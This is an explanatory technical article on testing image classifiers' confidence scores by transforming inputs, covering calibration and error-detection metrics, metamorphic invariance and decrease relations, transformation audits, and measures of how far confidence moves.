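# Testing a neural classifier's confidence scores by transforming its inputs

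## What a confidence score claims and how its reliability is judged

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. It might label a photograph "fox", "dog" or "cat", or assign a retinal scan to one of four diagnoses. A neural classifier does this with a neural network, a long series of calculations whose constants have been adjusted by training on examples with known answers. It also outputs a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that people read as the chance that the prediction is right. A hospital may accept the classifier's diagnosis when the score is high and pass the scan to a doctor when it is low. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example of a self-driving car, which should rely more on its other sensors when the camera network cannot confidently tell whether something blocks the road.

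A confidence score can be wrong, and a single output doesn't show whether it is. One family of tests therefore changes the input in a controlled way, such as by brightening or blurring a photograph, and compares the scores before and after. What this comparison can show depends on how the score is computed and what "reliable" means.

### From logits to probabilities

The last layer of the network computes one raw score per class, the logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and a higher one favours its class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

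$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$ and $K$ is the number of classes. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the terms add up to 1. Suppose a photograph of a fox produces these logits:

| Class | Logit | Exponential of the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| fox | 3.2 | 24.53 | 0.80 |
| dog | 1.7 | 5.47 | 0.18 |
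| cat | −0.4 | 0.67 | 0.02 |

The exponentials sum to 30.68, so the softmax probability of "fox" is 24.53 divided by 30.68, or 0.80. This is the largest entry in the last column, so the classifier predicts "fox" with a maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 0.80. The MSP is the usual confidence score.

The logit margin, the gap between the two largest logits, is 3.2 − 1.7 = 1.5. It determines the ratio of the top two classes' probabilities, so "fox" is $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5, times as probable as "dog" according to the network. The MSP also depends on the other logits. If the logit for "cat" rose to 1.7, the margin would still be 1.5, but the MSP would drop to 0.69.

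Softmax gives its outputs the form of probabilities, but nothing in the arithmetic makes 0.80 the chance that the prediction is right. The exponential also magnifies small differences, so adding 1 to the logit for "fox" raises the MSP from 0.80 to 0.92. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the mean top probability was 91%. One can also rescale the logits at will. Guo and colleagues divide all of them by a constant $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax. With $T = 2$, the network still classifies the photograph above as a fox, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change which logit is largest, but the MSP falls to 0.61. Whether 0.61 or 0.80 is the better number depends on how often such predictions are correct.

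### Two meanings of "reliable"

People who call a confidence score reliable may mean that it is calibrated: of all predictions with a score of 0.8, 80% are correct. In the notation of Guo and colleagues, with $\hat{Y}$ the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence, perfect calibration is

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

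Or they may mean that wrong predictions get lower scores than correct ones, so a user can detect errors and filter them out with a threshold. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, call the two uses "related but independent" and criticise research that combines them under the phrase "meaningful confidence values".

An invented example shows how much they can differ. A classifier labels ten images and gets seven right, and each prediction has two different confidence scores.

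| Score | On the seven correct predictions | On the three wrong predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat score | 0.70 each | 0.70 each | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Inflated score | 0.98 each | 0.90 each | 0.956 | 0.70 |

The flat score is perfectly calibrated, since 70% of the predictions at 0.70 are correct, but it can't help pick out the three errors. The inflated score is over-confident by 0.256, yet rejecting predictions that score below 0.95 removes all three errors and no correct predictions. The flat score is therefore better for estimating how many of next month's thousand cases the classifier will get wrong, but only the inflated score helps decide which cases to send to a human.

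### Measuring calibration

With finite data there are too few predictions at any exact value of the confidence to compute an accuracy there. The usual remedy is to sort the predictions into $M$ bins of equal width and compare accuracy with mean confidence inside each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, with each bin $B_m$ weighted by its share of the $n$ predictions:

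$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

With ten bins, all predictions with the flat score fall into one bin, where accuracy and mean confidence are both 0.70, so the ECE is 0. With the inflated score, seven preditions fall into the top bin, where accuracy is 1 and mean confidence is 0.98. The other three fall into the bin that ends at 0.90, where accuracy is 0 and mean confidence is 0.90. The ECE is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.284. This is slightly more than the over-confidence of 0.256 because the ECE adds the absolute gaps, so the slight under-confidence of the correct predictions doesn't offset the over-confidence of the wrong ones.

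The ECE also depends on how the scores are binned. Raising the scores of the three wrong predictions from 0.90 to 0.91 makes the scores worse, but it also puts all ten predictions in the top bin. Their mean confidence is then 0.959 and their accuracy is 0.70, so the ECE falls to 0.259. An ECE therefore means little without the number of bins, which is commonly fifteen.

### Measuring error detection

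Hendrycks and Gimpel interpret AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, as the probability that a randomly drawn correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one. Ties count as half. The ten predictions above form 7 × 3 = 21 such pairs. Under the flat score every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. Under the inflated score the correct prediction scores higher in all 21 pairs, so AUROC is 1.

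Most scores lie in between. Suppose a third score puts the ten predictions in this order, from most to least confident: four correct, one wrong, three correct, two wrong. The first error has four correct predictions above it and the other two have seven each, so the correct prediction ranks higher in 18 of the 21 pairs and the AUROC is 0.86. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot detect over-confidence. Squaring every score, for example, would leave it unchanged.

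The risk-coverage curve is closer to how people use a score in practice. To compute it, one keeps the most confident predictions and defers the rest. The coverage is the share of predictions kept, and the risk is the error rate among them. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) applies this curve to a classifier of cervical cell images. For the mixed score, the curve is as follows.

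| Predictions kept | Coverage | Errors among them | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 8 | 80% | 1 | 12.5% |
| 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% |

*ShiftGuard* (2026), a paper on risk control in image classification, summarizes the curve by the area under it (AURC), calculated as the average risk over all possible cut-offs: $\mathrm{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k$, where $R_k$ is the error rate among the $k$ most confident of the $N$ predictions. Lower is better. The mixed score has an AURC of 0.116 and the inflated score 0.065. The flat score ties all the predictions. *ShiftGuard* handles ties by taking the expected risk under a random order, which is 0.30 at every cut-off, so the flat score's AURC is also 0.30.

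The inflated score ranks the predictions perfectly, but its AURC is still above zero because keeping all ten predictions means keeping the errors too. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules, warns that a model with a high overall error has a high AURC even if its score separates right from wrong predictions perfectly. A classifier that errs 5% of the time and gives every prediction the same score has an AURC of 0.05, which is better than the inflated score's, even though a constant score cannot rank predictions.

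Jaeger and colleagues consider this dependence on accuracy an advantage. Some methods for improving confidence also alter the classifier, and a method that made the classifier worse could raise its AUROC by adding errors that are easy to spot. AURC penalizes the extra errors. The dispute matters less for tests that only transform inputs, since the classifier and its errors on the original images stay the same whichever confidence score is used. Either measure can therefore fairly compare scores on those images, though AURC values from different papers are rarely comparable. For example, the Pap smear paper and *ShiftGuard* use different integration rules.

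### The two properties in real networks

Real networks also produce inflated scores. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network with an error rate of about 5%. Its MSP was good at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.93, but it was badly misleading as a probability, averaging 0.80 on the wrong predictions.

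Guo and colleagues found the same inflation across the larger networks of the time. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for a 5-layer one. Tuning the temperature on held-out examples reduced the larger network's ECE to 1.3%. But Minderer and colleagues later found that newer architectures without convolutions (the sliding filters of earlier image networks) were well calibrated.

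Better calibration does not always come with better ranking, either. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, took four convolutional networks already trained on a large image collection and fitted only a new last layer for each dataset. The networks' ECE was 0.008 to 0.017 on CIFAR-10 and 0.022 to 0.059 on STL-10, another ten-class photograph collection, so calibration was worse on STL-10. But the average AUROC of the MSP was better on STL-10, at 0.950 compared with 0.883 on CIFAR-10.

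Improving calibration can even worsen the ranking. In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained networks with several techniques known to improve calibration, then measured error detection. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full certainty, lowered the AUROC of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 from 0.90 to 0.81 and raised the AURC from 0.010 to 0.026. Focal loss did less damage on CIFAR-100, where it cut the ECE from 15.0% to 5.7% and lowered the AUROC only from 0.849 to 0.846. Zhu and colleagues attribute the harm to these techniques lowering confidence on all examples, including correctly classified ones, which narrows the gap in confidence between correct and wrong predictions.

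Temperature scaling has less effect on the ranking of predictions by MSP. Kalita and Singh write that it leaves this ranking unchanged, which is exactly true for two classes and nearly true for more. With more than two classes, how much a prediction's MSP drops depends on all its logits, so a few predictions can swap places. Kalita and Singh's averages before and after scaling were both 0.876.

### The missing labels

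Except for mean confidence, every measure so far requires the correct label for each image, because it depends on which predictions are marked correct or wrong. ECE compares mean confidence with accuracy, AUROC compares the confidence scores of correct and wrong predictions, and risk is an error rate.

In *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing*, Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues (2018) describe an independent team that receives a finished classifier to check before release. The classifier may be given any image, so no list of test cases can cover all its inputs. For many inputs, the right answer is unknown or too expensive to obtain. A single wrong answer is also weak evidence of a bug, because nobody expects a classifier to be right every time. They show an image that a classifier has plainly mislabelled, with a score of 0.882,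 and ask how a tester could establish that 0.882 is the correct score.

A label would show that the prediction was wrong, but not whether its confidence of 0.882 was right, because a calibrated classifier is wrong in about 12% of its predictions at that confidence. Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, so a tester cannot look up the right confidence for a single image.

### Checking a relation instead of an answer

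In 1998, T. Y. Chen proposed metamorphic testing as a way to test programs whose correct output nobody knows in advance. The tester runs the program several times on related inputs and checks a relation that must hold between the outputs. For example, a program that computes sines to a hundred digits can be tested with the identity sin x = sin(π − x). The tester runs it on 1.234 and on π − 1.234. If the results differ by more than rounding error, at least one of them is wrong, so the tester has found a fault without knowing the correct value. If the results agree, the program may still be faulty. A program that returned 2 sin x, for instance, would pass.

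Dwarakanath and colleagues applied the idea to image classifiers. One of their programs classifies handwritten digits with a support vector machine, an older type of classifier that draws boundaries between classes. They reordered the pixels of every training and test image in the same way, retrained the classifier, and required the same predictions and scores to within a millionth. Reordering should not change the results because the machine compares images using sums over pixels, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Relations of this kind caught 71% of the bugs the researchers planted in this program and in a neural one.

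Two relations of the same form apply to confidence. Write $c(x)$ for the confidence on input $x$ and $T(x)$ for the transformed input.

- The **invariance relation**: if $T$ leaves the correct answer and the evidence for it intact, then $c(T(x)) \approx c(x)$. A slightly brighter photograph of a fox should still score about 0.80.
- The **decrease relation**: if $T$ removes information needed to identify the correct answer, then $c(T(x)) < c(x)$. A photograph so blurred that the fox could be a dog should score less.

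Both compare the classifier's outputs with each other, so neither needs a label. Kalita and Singh, for example, record how many of six mild changes leave the predicted class unchanged (label stability) and how far the top probability moves on average (confidence deviation). The tester does need to judge correctly whether a given change leaves the evidence intact, because no theorem guarantees this as one does for the reordered pixels. A violation is therefore evidence against the confidence score, not proof of a programming error.

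A tester can still use the invariance relation to detect a calibration fault without labels. Suppose the tester brightens a hundred photographs, and neither the correct labels nor the predicted classes change. The accuracy, though unknown, is then the same before and after. If the mean confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.70, at least one of those averages must differ from the accuracy by 0.10 or more, but the test does not show which one.

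Equal mean confidence on the original and transformed inputs does not show that the scores are reliable, because a mean of 0.90 on both is compatible with an accuracy of 0.90 or 0.50. Kalita and Singh distinguish accuracy, which is agreement with the true label, from consistency under transformation, which is the model's agreement with itself. A classifier that mistakes foxes for dogs may return "dog" at 0.95 for a photograph of a fox, 0.95 for a brighter version and 0.60 for a blurred one. It satisfies both relations but is wrong all three times. Kalita and Singh found many such stable errors in networks that classify retinal scans.

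## Choosing transformations and stating what confidence should do

Before running the classifier, a tester lists candidate changes to the input, such as mirroring, blurring or cropping. For each change, the tester decides whether it preserves the correct class and the evidence for that class, then writes down what should happen to the confidence score.

### Sorting the candidates

A label-preserving transformation leaves the correct answer the same. An evidence-reducing transformation removes information needed to identify the correct answer. Many transformations do both. For example, shrinking the dog in a photograph to half its size doesn't change the correct label, but it makes the dog harder to recognise. Jang, Lee and Weimer (2020), in *Improving Classifier Confidence Using Lossy Label-Invariant Transformations*, expect the same prediction with lower confidence after such a change. Shrinking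 can therefore be used to test whether confidence falls when it should, but not whether it stays the same when it should.

For a classifier of animal photographs, the judgements might look like this:

| Change | Correct class | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror image | Same | All kept |
| Rotation by 2° | Same | Nearly all kept, apart from the corners |
| Brightness or contrast up by 10% | Same | Nearly all kept, unless many pixels reach pure white or black |
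| Blur | Same if slight | Fine detail lost |
| Random noise | Same if slight | Fine detail masked |
| JPEG compression | Same at high quality | Fine detail lost, block patterns added |
| Cropping | Same if the animal stays in the frame | Everything outside the crop lost |

These judgements depend on the task as much as on the transformation. Mirroring turns the letter b into a d, and rotating a 6 by 180 degrees turns it into a 9. Changing the brightness is harmless when the classes are foxes and dogs, but brightness is the main evidence when they are day and night. Cropping out the background can also remove evidence, because woodland makes a fox more likely than a dog.

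The expected effect on confidence also depends on the strength of the transformation. Jang and colleagues list blur, lossy compression, random pixel changes and darkening as changes that should lower confidence. Kalita and Singh use mild blur, JPEG compression, noise and a 10% brightness increase as changes that should not change the prediction. Both can be right, because the first set might reduce a photograph to a tenth of its original brightness, while the second might leave it looking almost the same. At intermediate strengths, a tester cannot say which relation should hold. It is simplest to leave these out and use clearly mild settings for the invariance relation and clearly damaging ones for the decrease relation.

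The size of the change in pixel values doesn't determine whether people would still give an image the same label. *Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) separates natural transformations, such as rotation and zooming, from small pixel distortions. People give the same answer after either kind, but a rotation can change the pixel values greatly.

### When confidence should stay the same

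An ideal classifier would output the posterior, which is the true probability of each class given the image. Write $P(x,k)$ for the probability that image $x$ turns up with correct class $k$. The posterior is

$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{P(x,k)}{\sum_j P(x,j)}.$$

Suppose that the transformation $T$ is invertible, so each transformed image comes from exactly one original, and that transforming every image leaves the joint distribution of images and labels unchanged. Then $P(T(x),k) = P(x,k)$ for every class, and

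$$P(k \mid T(x)) = \frac{P(T(x),k)}{\sum_j P(T(x),j)} = \frac{P(x,k)}{\sum_j P(x,j)} = P(k \mid x).$$

Every class keeps its probability, so the top-class confidence should stay exactly the same for each image. *Deep invariant networks with differentiable augmentation layers* (2022) builds networks whose outputs satisfy this condition.

A transformation can preserve the label and still change the ideal confidence. Suppose that, in a million photographs, one small, blurry picture turns up eight times as a fox and twice as a dog. The ideal confidence that it shows a fox is 0.8. If its mirror image turns up in the same proportions, the ideal confidence for the mirror image is also 0.8. But suppose the fox pictures come from a trail camera that foxes nearly always pass from right to left, and the mirror image turns up four times as each animal. The ideal confidence for the mirror image in this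 collection is then 0.5, even though mirroring a photograph doesn't change the animal in it.

The tester then has to decide whether direction should count as evidence. If the classifier will only run on that camera, direction should count, and the invariance relation is wrong. If the classifier will run elsewhere, direction is a misleading cue, and a failed invariance test would show that the classifier relies on it.

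The result also holds if the transformation changes the joint distribution but keeps the proportions between the classes the same for each image. For example, if an image appeared eight times as a fox and twice as a dog, and its mirror image appeared four times as a fox and once as a dog, the mirror image would be half as common, but the posterior probability of a fox would be 0.8 for both.

Few transformations meet the conditions exactly. Mirroring is invertible, since doing it twice restores the photograph. Raising brightness by 10% turns every pixel above about 91% of full brightness pure white, erasing the differences among them. Rotation pushes the corners out of the frame. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (2019) covers both exact and approximate invariance of the distribution. For brightness changes and small rotations, the tester can only expect confidence to stay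 nearly the same.

The conditions can also fail outright. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (2023) classifies symmetries built into a network by how they fit the data, and testers can classify their transformations the same way. For a network whose output cannot change under a transformation, the symmetry is correct if transformed inputs still occur in the data with the same label, incorrect if they occur with a different label, and extrinsic if they never occur. Mirroring foxes is normally correct, and turning sixes upside down is incorrect. Photographic negatives are extrinsic for a collection of ordinary photographs. The data do not determine a posterior for them, so the tester must justify the expected confidence some other way.

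Requiring invariance where it should not hold would favour a worse classifier. Suppose a dataset has 60 sixes and 40 nines, and each nine looks exactly like one of the sixes turned upside down. A classifier that gives the same output before and after half a turn must get at least 40% of the digits wrong. If it also gives every prediction a score of 0.99, it passes the invariance test but is over-confident by at least 0.39. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (Berman, Ginesin and colleagues, 2025) proves bounds on the calibration error of networks with built-in symmetries. Its experiments confirm that a mismatch between the network's symmetry and the data can increase that error.

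### When confidence should fall

Blurring or shrinking can make different images indistinguishable. If $T$ turns several images into the same result $z$, the ideal classifier can only average their posteriors, weighted by how often each image occurs:

$$P(k \mid z) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[P(k \mid X) \mid T(X) = z\bigr].$$

Its top-class confidence on $z$ is the largest of these averages, and

$$\max_k \mathbb{E}\bigl[P(k \mid X) \mid T(X)=z\bigr] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max_k P(k \mid X) \mid T(X)=z\bigr].$$

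The left side is the highest average probability that any single class receives across the group of images. The right side averages each image's own highest class probability, so it cannot be smaller. Averaging over all results $z$ shows that mean top-class confidence cannot rise.

Take three equally likely images, A, B and C, which the classifier must label "cat" or "dog". A strong blur makes them indistinguishable.

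| Image | P(cat) | Best guess before | Confidence before | Best guess after | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | cat | 0.95 | cat | 0.65 |
| B | 0.55 | cat | 0.55 | cat | 0.65 |
| C | 0.45 | dog | 0.55 | cat | 0.65 |
| Mean | 0.65 | | 0.683 | | 0.65 |

The mean confidence falls from 0.683 to 0.65, but the top-class confidence rises on two of the three images, even though the classifier is ideal. It rises from 0.55 to 0.65 on image B, and it also rises on image C, where the predicted class changes from "dog" to "cat".

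The decrease relation $c(T(x)) < c(x)$ is therefore unsafe for single images. Jang and colleagues expect a well-calibrated classifier to become less confident after a lossy change, which is sensible for a clear photograph like A. But image B started with a score near 0.5, and after the blur it shares a score with images that are more likely to show cats, so its score can rise. A tester should state the decrease relation for the mean over many images, but can apply the invariance relation to each image separately.

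Even the mean does not have to fall. If the blur merged only A and B, both would have a confidence of 0.75 and C would keep 0.55, so the mean would still be 0.683. The blur would destroy information, but "cat" would remain the best guess for both images. The mean falls only when the transformation merges images with different best guesses. *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (2019) makes the corresponding point that many non-invertible changes leave the lowest achievable error rate unchanged.

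For an ideal classifier, mean top-class confidence equals accuracy, so the result also applies to error rates. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2025) proves for two classes that no processing of the input can lower the optimal classifier's error rate. *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (2020) has a more general version that holds for any loss function, meaning any rule for penalising mistakes.

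All these results assume that the transformation uses only the image and perhaps random noise unrelated to the label. Cropping every photograph to its central half satisfies this assumption. Having someone who knows the label crop around the fox violates it, because the crop's position carries information about the label. As a result, even an ideal classifier's confidence could rise on average.

### What changes with a real network

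These derivations assume an ideal classifier that computes its posteriors from the distribution of the transformed images. A real network's parameters are fixed and were usually fitted to untransformed images, so its scores on transformed images are not guaranteed to follow either relation.

Some departures are harmless, because discarding data can make a retrained classifier more accurate. Turgeman and Tirer study a simple classifier that assigns each input to the nearer of two class averages, which it estimates from training data. With 50 training examples per class, a thousand measurements per input and true averages four standard deviations apart, their formula gives an error of about 14%. Reducing the inputs to a hundred measurements, in a way that preserves the whole difference between the averages, and retraining the classifier lowers the error to about 4%. The ideal classifier's error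 is 2.3% in both cases, but the class averages are easier to estimate with fewer measurements per input, so a calibrated score should rise.

Turgeman and Tirer set aside the easier case of a trained classifier applied to unfamiliar data, where processing helps if it makes the inputs more like the training data. For instance, slightly blurring a grainy photograph can remove some grain and rightly raise the confidence. The decrease relation is therefore safest on clean images that resemble the training set.

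Unfamiliar inputs complicate the invariance relation as well. A rotated photograph may have black corners, which were absent from the training data. If the network's accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.80 on rotated images and its mean confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.81, confidence has tracked accuracy well. The invariance relation has failed, but the fault is in the classification rather than the confidence score. Testing the network on a few hundred labelled images, before and after transforming them, can distinguish this case from one where confidence falls but accuracy doesn't.

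### Auditing the transformations

A transformation may do more or less than its name suggests. Kalita and Singh checked their six mild changes on each dataset by measuring the distance between the original and changed image at the network's input, which is the square root of the summed squared differences in pixel values. They also measured the flip rate, the share of images whose predicted class changed, averaged over their four convolutional networks. OCTMNIST, in the right half of the table, is a set of small retinal scans.

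| Change | CIFAR-10: distance | CIFAR-10: flips | OCTMNIST: distance | OCTMNIST: flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 2° | 15.2 | 9.8% | 0.0 | 0.0% |
| Brightness × 1.1 | 19.1 | 2.8% | 8.3 | 3.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 2.6 | 6.1% | 2.6 | 21.9% |
| Contrast × 1.1 | 7.6 | 2.5% | 5.4 | 3.6% |
| Slight blur | 5.5 | 9.1% | 6.1 | 14.9% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 9.3 | 21.7% | 0.6 | 2.3% |

On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression moved the images about half as far as the brightness change did but flipped nearly eight times as many predictions. Distance is therefore a poor guide to how many predictions a transformation will flip. The same noise flipped 6.1% of predictions on CIFAR-10 and 21.9% on OCTMNIST, so a setting that is mild on one dataset may be severe on another.

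Resolution may explain part of the JPEG result. Kalita and Singh compressed each image at its original size before enlarging it to 224 pixels across, so a compression artifact in a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image became seven times as wide. The flip rate was 5.1% on STL-10, whose images are 96 pixels wide, and 3.2% on a set of 150-pixel scene photographs. The datasets also differ in other ways, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of resolution.

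The rotation had no effect on OCTMNIST because the scans are only 28 pixels wide. Their outermost pixels lie 13.5 pixels from the centre line, and a 2° turn shifts them by about 13.5 × sin 2° = 0.47 pixels. Kalita and Singh's rotation takes the nearest original pixel, so a shift of less than half a pixel rounds to zero. In a 32-pixel image, the corresponding shift is 0.54 pixels, and some pixels do move.

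A transformation that has no effect, like this rotation, passes every invariance test and inflates the average. One network's label stability on OCTMNIST was 0.913 averaged over all six transformations, but would be 0.896 without the rotation.

Kalita and Singh also checked whether the changes preserved the class. They showed 420 pictures from the three photograph datasets, without their labels, to a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. The set contained 360 transformed pictures, 20 for each change on each dataset, and 60 unmodified controls. The model assigned the original class to all 420.

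This is fairly weak support. With no failures among 20 images, the failure rate for a given change on a given dataset could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The check also included no deliberately ruined images to test whether the model can detect a lost label. Kalita and Singh did not screen OCTMNIST or use human raters, and they do not claim that every transformed image keeps its label.

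A transformation can preserve an image's class but remove some of the evidence for it. For example, people may still name the animal in a compressed photograph correctly but find it harder to identify. A better test than checking the class alone would be to show the original and transformed images to separate groups of people and compare how often the people within each group agree on the answer. If agreement dropped from 95% to 80%, the transformation would have reduced the evidence even though the majority answer stayed the same.

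### Letting the model judge its own test

Human checks are slow, so some researchers have automated the choice of transformations. Tambon, Antoniol and Khomh (2021) developed HOMRS, a tool that builds chains of up to three basic changes, such as a rotation followed by a blur and a shift. It searches for small sets of chains that activate many parts of the network, differ from one another and change the predicted class on as many images as possible.

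A search of this kind could succeed simply by ruining the images, so HOMRS accepts a chain only if the network stays certain enough on the results. It measures certainty by Monte Carlo dropout: the network processes the same image many times with randomly chosen units switched off, and HOMRS derives the certainty from the averaged outputs. HOMRS then records what share of the transformed images exceeds each certainty level $t$. This share must stay above the bar

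$$C(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl((1-t^3)\,u + (1+t^3)\,l\bigr),$$

where $u$ is the share of normal images above that level and $l$ the share of pure-noise images. For example, if 90% of normal images and 20% of noise images exceed a certainty of 0.5, at least 51% of the transformed images must do so too. Tambon and colleagues chose the exponent by trial and error and write that the threshold needs further proof.

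On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, three of 30 randomly built sets contained a chain that fell below the filter's threshold. Those sets had also changed the most predictions, which suggests that the filter catches damaging changes. Such a filter is defensible when the goal is to find wrong classifications, as it is for HOMRS.

For testing confidence, however, HOMRS's validity check is circular, because it relies on the certainty of the network being tested. Suppose brightening a hundred clear photographs makes the network's certainty collapse, so that only 30 of them exceed 0.5. The invariance relation should reveal this fault, but HOMRS would reject brightening as invalid and remove it from the test. Conversely, if a blur erases the animals completely and the network remains highly certain, HOMRS would accept the blur as valid. The certainty from dropout differs from the maximum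 softmax probability, but both come from the same network and may well share its faults.

Tambon and colleagues avoid relying on an outside judge because people can be fooled and cannot inspect thousands of generated images, pixel distances ignore meaning, and a second model makes its own errors. One such model they tested, trained to recognise valid digits, rejected over 90% of a set of adversarial examples, which are slightly altered images designed to mislead a network. Human inspection is more practical when the list holds only eight changes at fixed settings. If people inspected 300 transformed images for each change and found that every label still applied, each change would probably invalidate the label in less than about 1% of images.

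Using the flip rates in Kalita and Singh's audit to choose transformations could lead to the same circularity. A tester who dropped JPEG compression because it flips 21.7% of the predictions would be removing a test because the network had failed it. A high flip rate is a reason to look at the images again. The pixel distance doesn't depend on the network's predictions, so a distance of zero is a good reason to discard a change or increase its strength.

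### Writing down the expected response

Once the transformations have passed inspection, the tester records the exact settings, the images they apply to and the expected response. For the animal classifier, part of the record might read:

| Change | Images | Expected response | A failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror image | All | Confidence nearly unchanged on each image | Reliance on the direction the animal faces |
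| Brightness × 1.1 | Those with few nearly white pixels | Confidence nearly unchanged on each image | Reliance on the lighting |
| Blur that makes human raters disagree more often | Clean, sharp photographs | Lower mean confidence, with rises allowed on single images | Confidence that ignores lost detail |

Stating the prediction before the test matters because almost any result is easy to explain afterwards. If compression lowers the confidence, a tester can say that it removed evidence, and if the confidence doesn't change, that the evidence was still there. A prediction made in advance rules out one of these explanations. Kalita and Singh wrote down five predictions before testing their scores on attacked and unfamiliar images. Three held, one failed in one respect and one held only in part. Because they had written all five down, they had to report the last two as well.

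## Measuring how far confidence moves and deciding whether the test is passed

Before judging whether a classifier's confidence stays nearly unchanged, the tester has to choose how to measure the change on each image and decide how much change is too much. The common measures can give very different results for the same image.

### One photograph and four altered copies

Suppose a classifier has only two classes, cat and dog, and labels a photograph "cat" with a confidence of 0.90. The tester makes four altered copies, and the classifier returns cat at 0.88, cat at 0.60, dog at 0.90 and cat at 0.82.

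Kalita and Singh summarise such results with label stability (LS), confidence deviation (CD) and the consistency score (CS). Let $\hat{y}$ be the predicted class and $c$ the top-class probability on the original, and let $\hat{y}_i$ and $c_i$ be the same quantities on copy $i$ of $m$. Then

$$\mathrm{LS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = \hat{y}], \qquad \mathrm{CD} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} |c - c_i|, \qquad \mathrm{CS} = \alpha\,\mathrm{LS} + (1-\alpha)(1-\mathrm{CD}).$$

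The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise. Three of the four copies keep the class "cat", so LS is 0.75. The top probability moves by 0.02, 0.30, 0 and 0.08, so CD is 0.10. Kalita and Singh set the weight $\alpha$ to 0.5, which gives a CS of 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.825.

LS does not account for confidence, so the fall from 0.90 to 0.60 on the second copy does not affect it. The third copy is the worst result of the four, because the classifier reversed its answer without losing any confidence. Yet it adds nothing to CD, because CD compares confidence scores regardless of class, and the score is 0.90 for both "cat" and "dog".

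CS reflects the flip through LS, but different kinds of instability can produce the same CS. If the classifier had answered "cat" at 0.55 on all four copies, LS would be 1, CD would be 0.35 and CS would again be 0.825. Kalita and Singh therefore always report LS and CD next to CS, and use CS only to rank predictions.

### Following the original class

The simplest fix is to track the probability of the class that the classifier chose for the original image. On the third copy, the probability of "cat" falls from 0.90 to 0.10, a change of 0.80. The mean change over the four copies is then 0.30, three times the CD.

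Total variation is another repair, and it compares all the class probabilities. If $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$ on the original and $q_k$ its probability on the copy, then

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|.$$

With two classes, whatever "cat" loses "dog" gains, so total variation equals the change in the probability of "cat".

Two further measures come from information theory. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence weights the logarithm of each probability ratio by the original probability, and the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence compares both sets of probabilities with their average, $a = (p+q)/2$:

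$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}, \qquad \mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,a).$$

| Copy | Change in top probability | Total variation | KL | JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| cat 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.226 | 0.063 |
| dog 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.758 | 0.368 |
| cat 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.025 | 0.007 |
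| Mean | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.503 | 0.110 |

KL has no upper limit and grows quickly when the classifier gives the original class a tiny probability on the copy. If "cat" fell from 0.90 to 0.01, KL would be 3.8, and if it fell to 0.001, KL would be 5.9, although total variation would be about 0.9 in both cases. A few such images can dominate an average. KL also depends on the order of comparison. For the second copy, it is 0.226 from original to copy but 0.311 from copy to original. JS is symmetric and cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69, but its values are hard to translate into confidence. Few testers could say whether a JS of 0.063 is acceptable, but they can easily interpret a fall of 0.30 in the probability of "cat".

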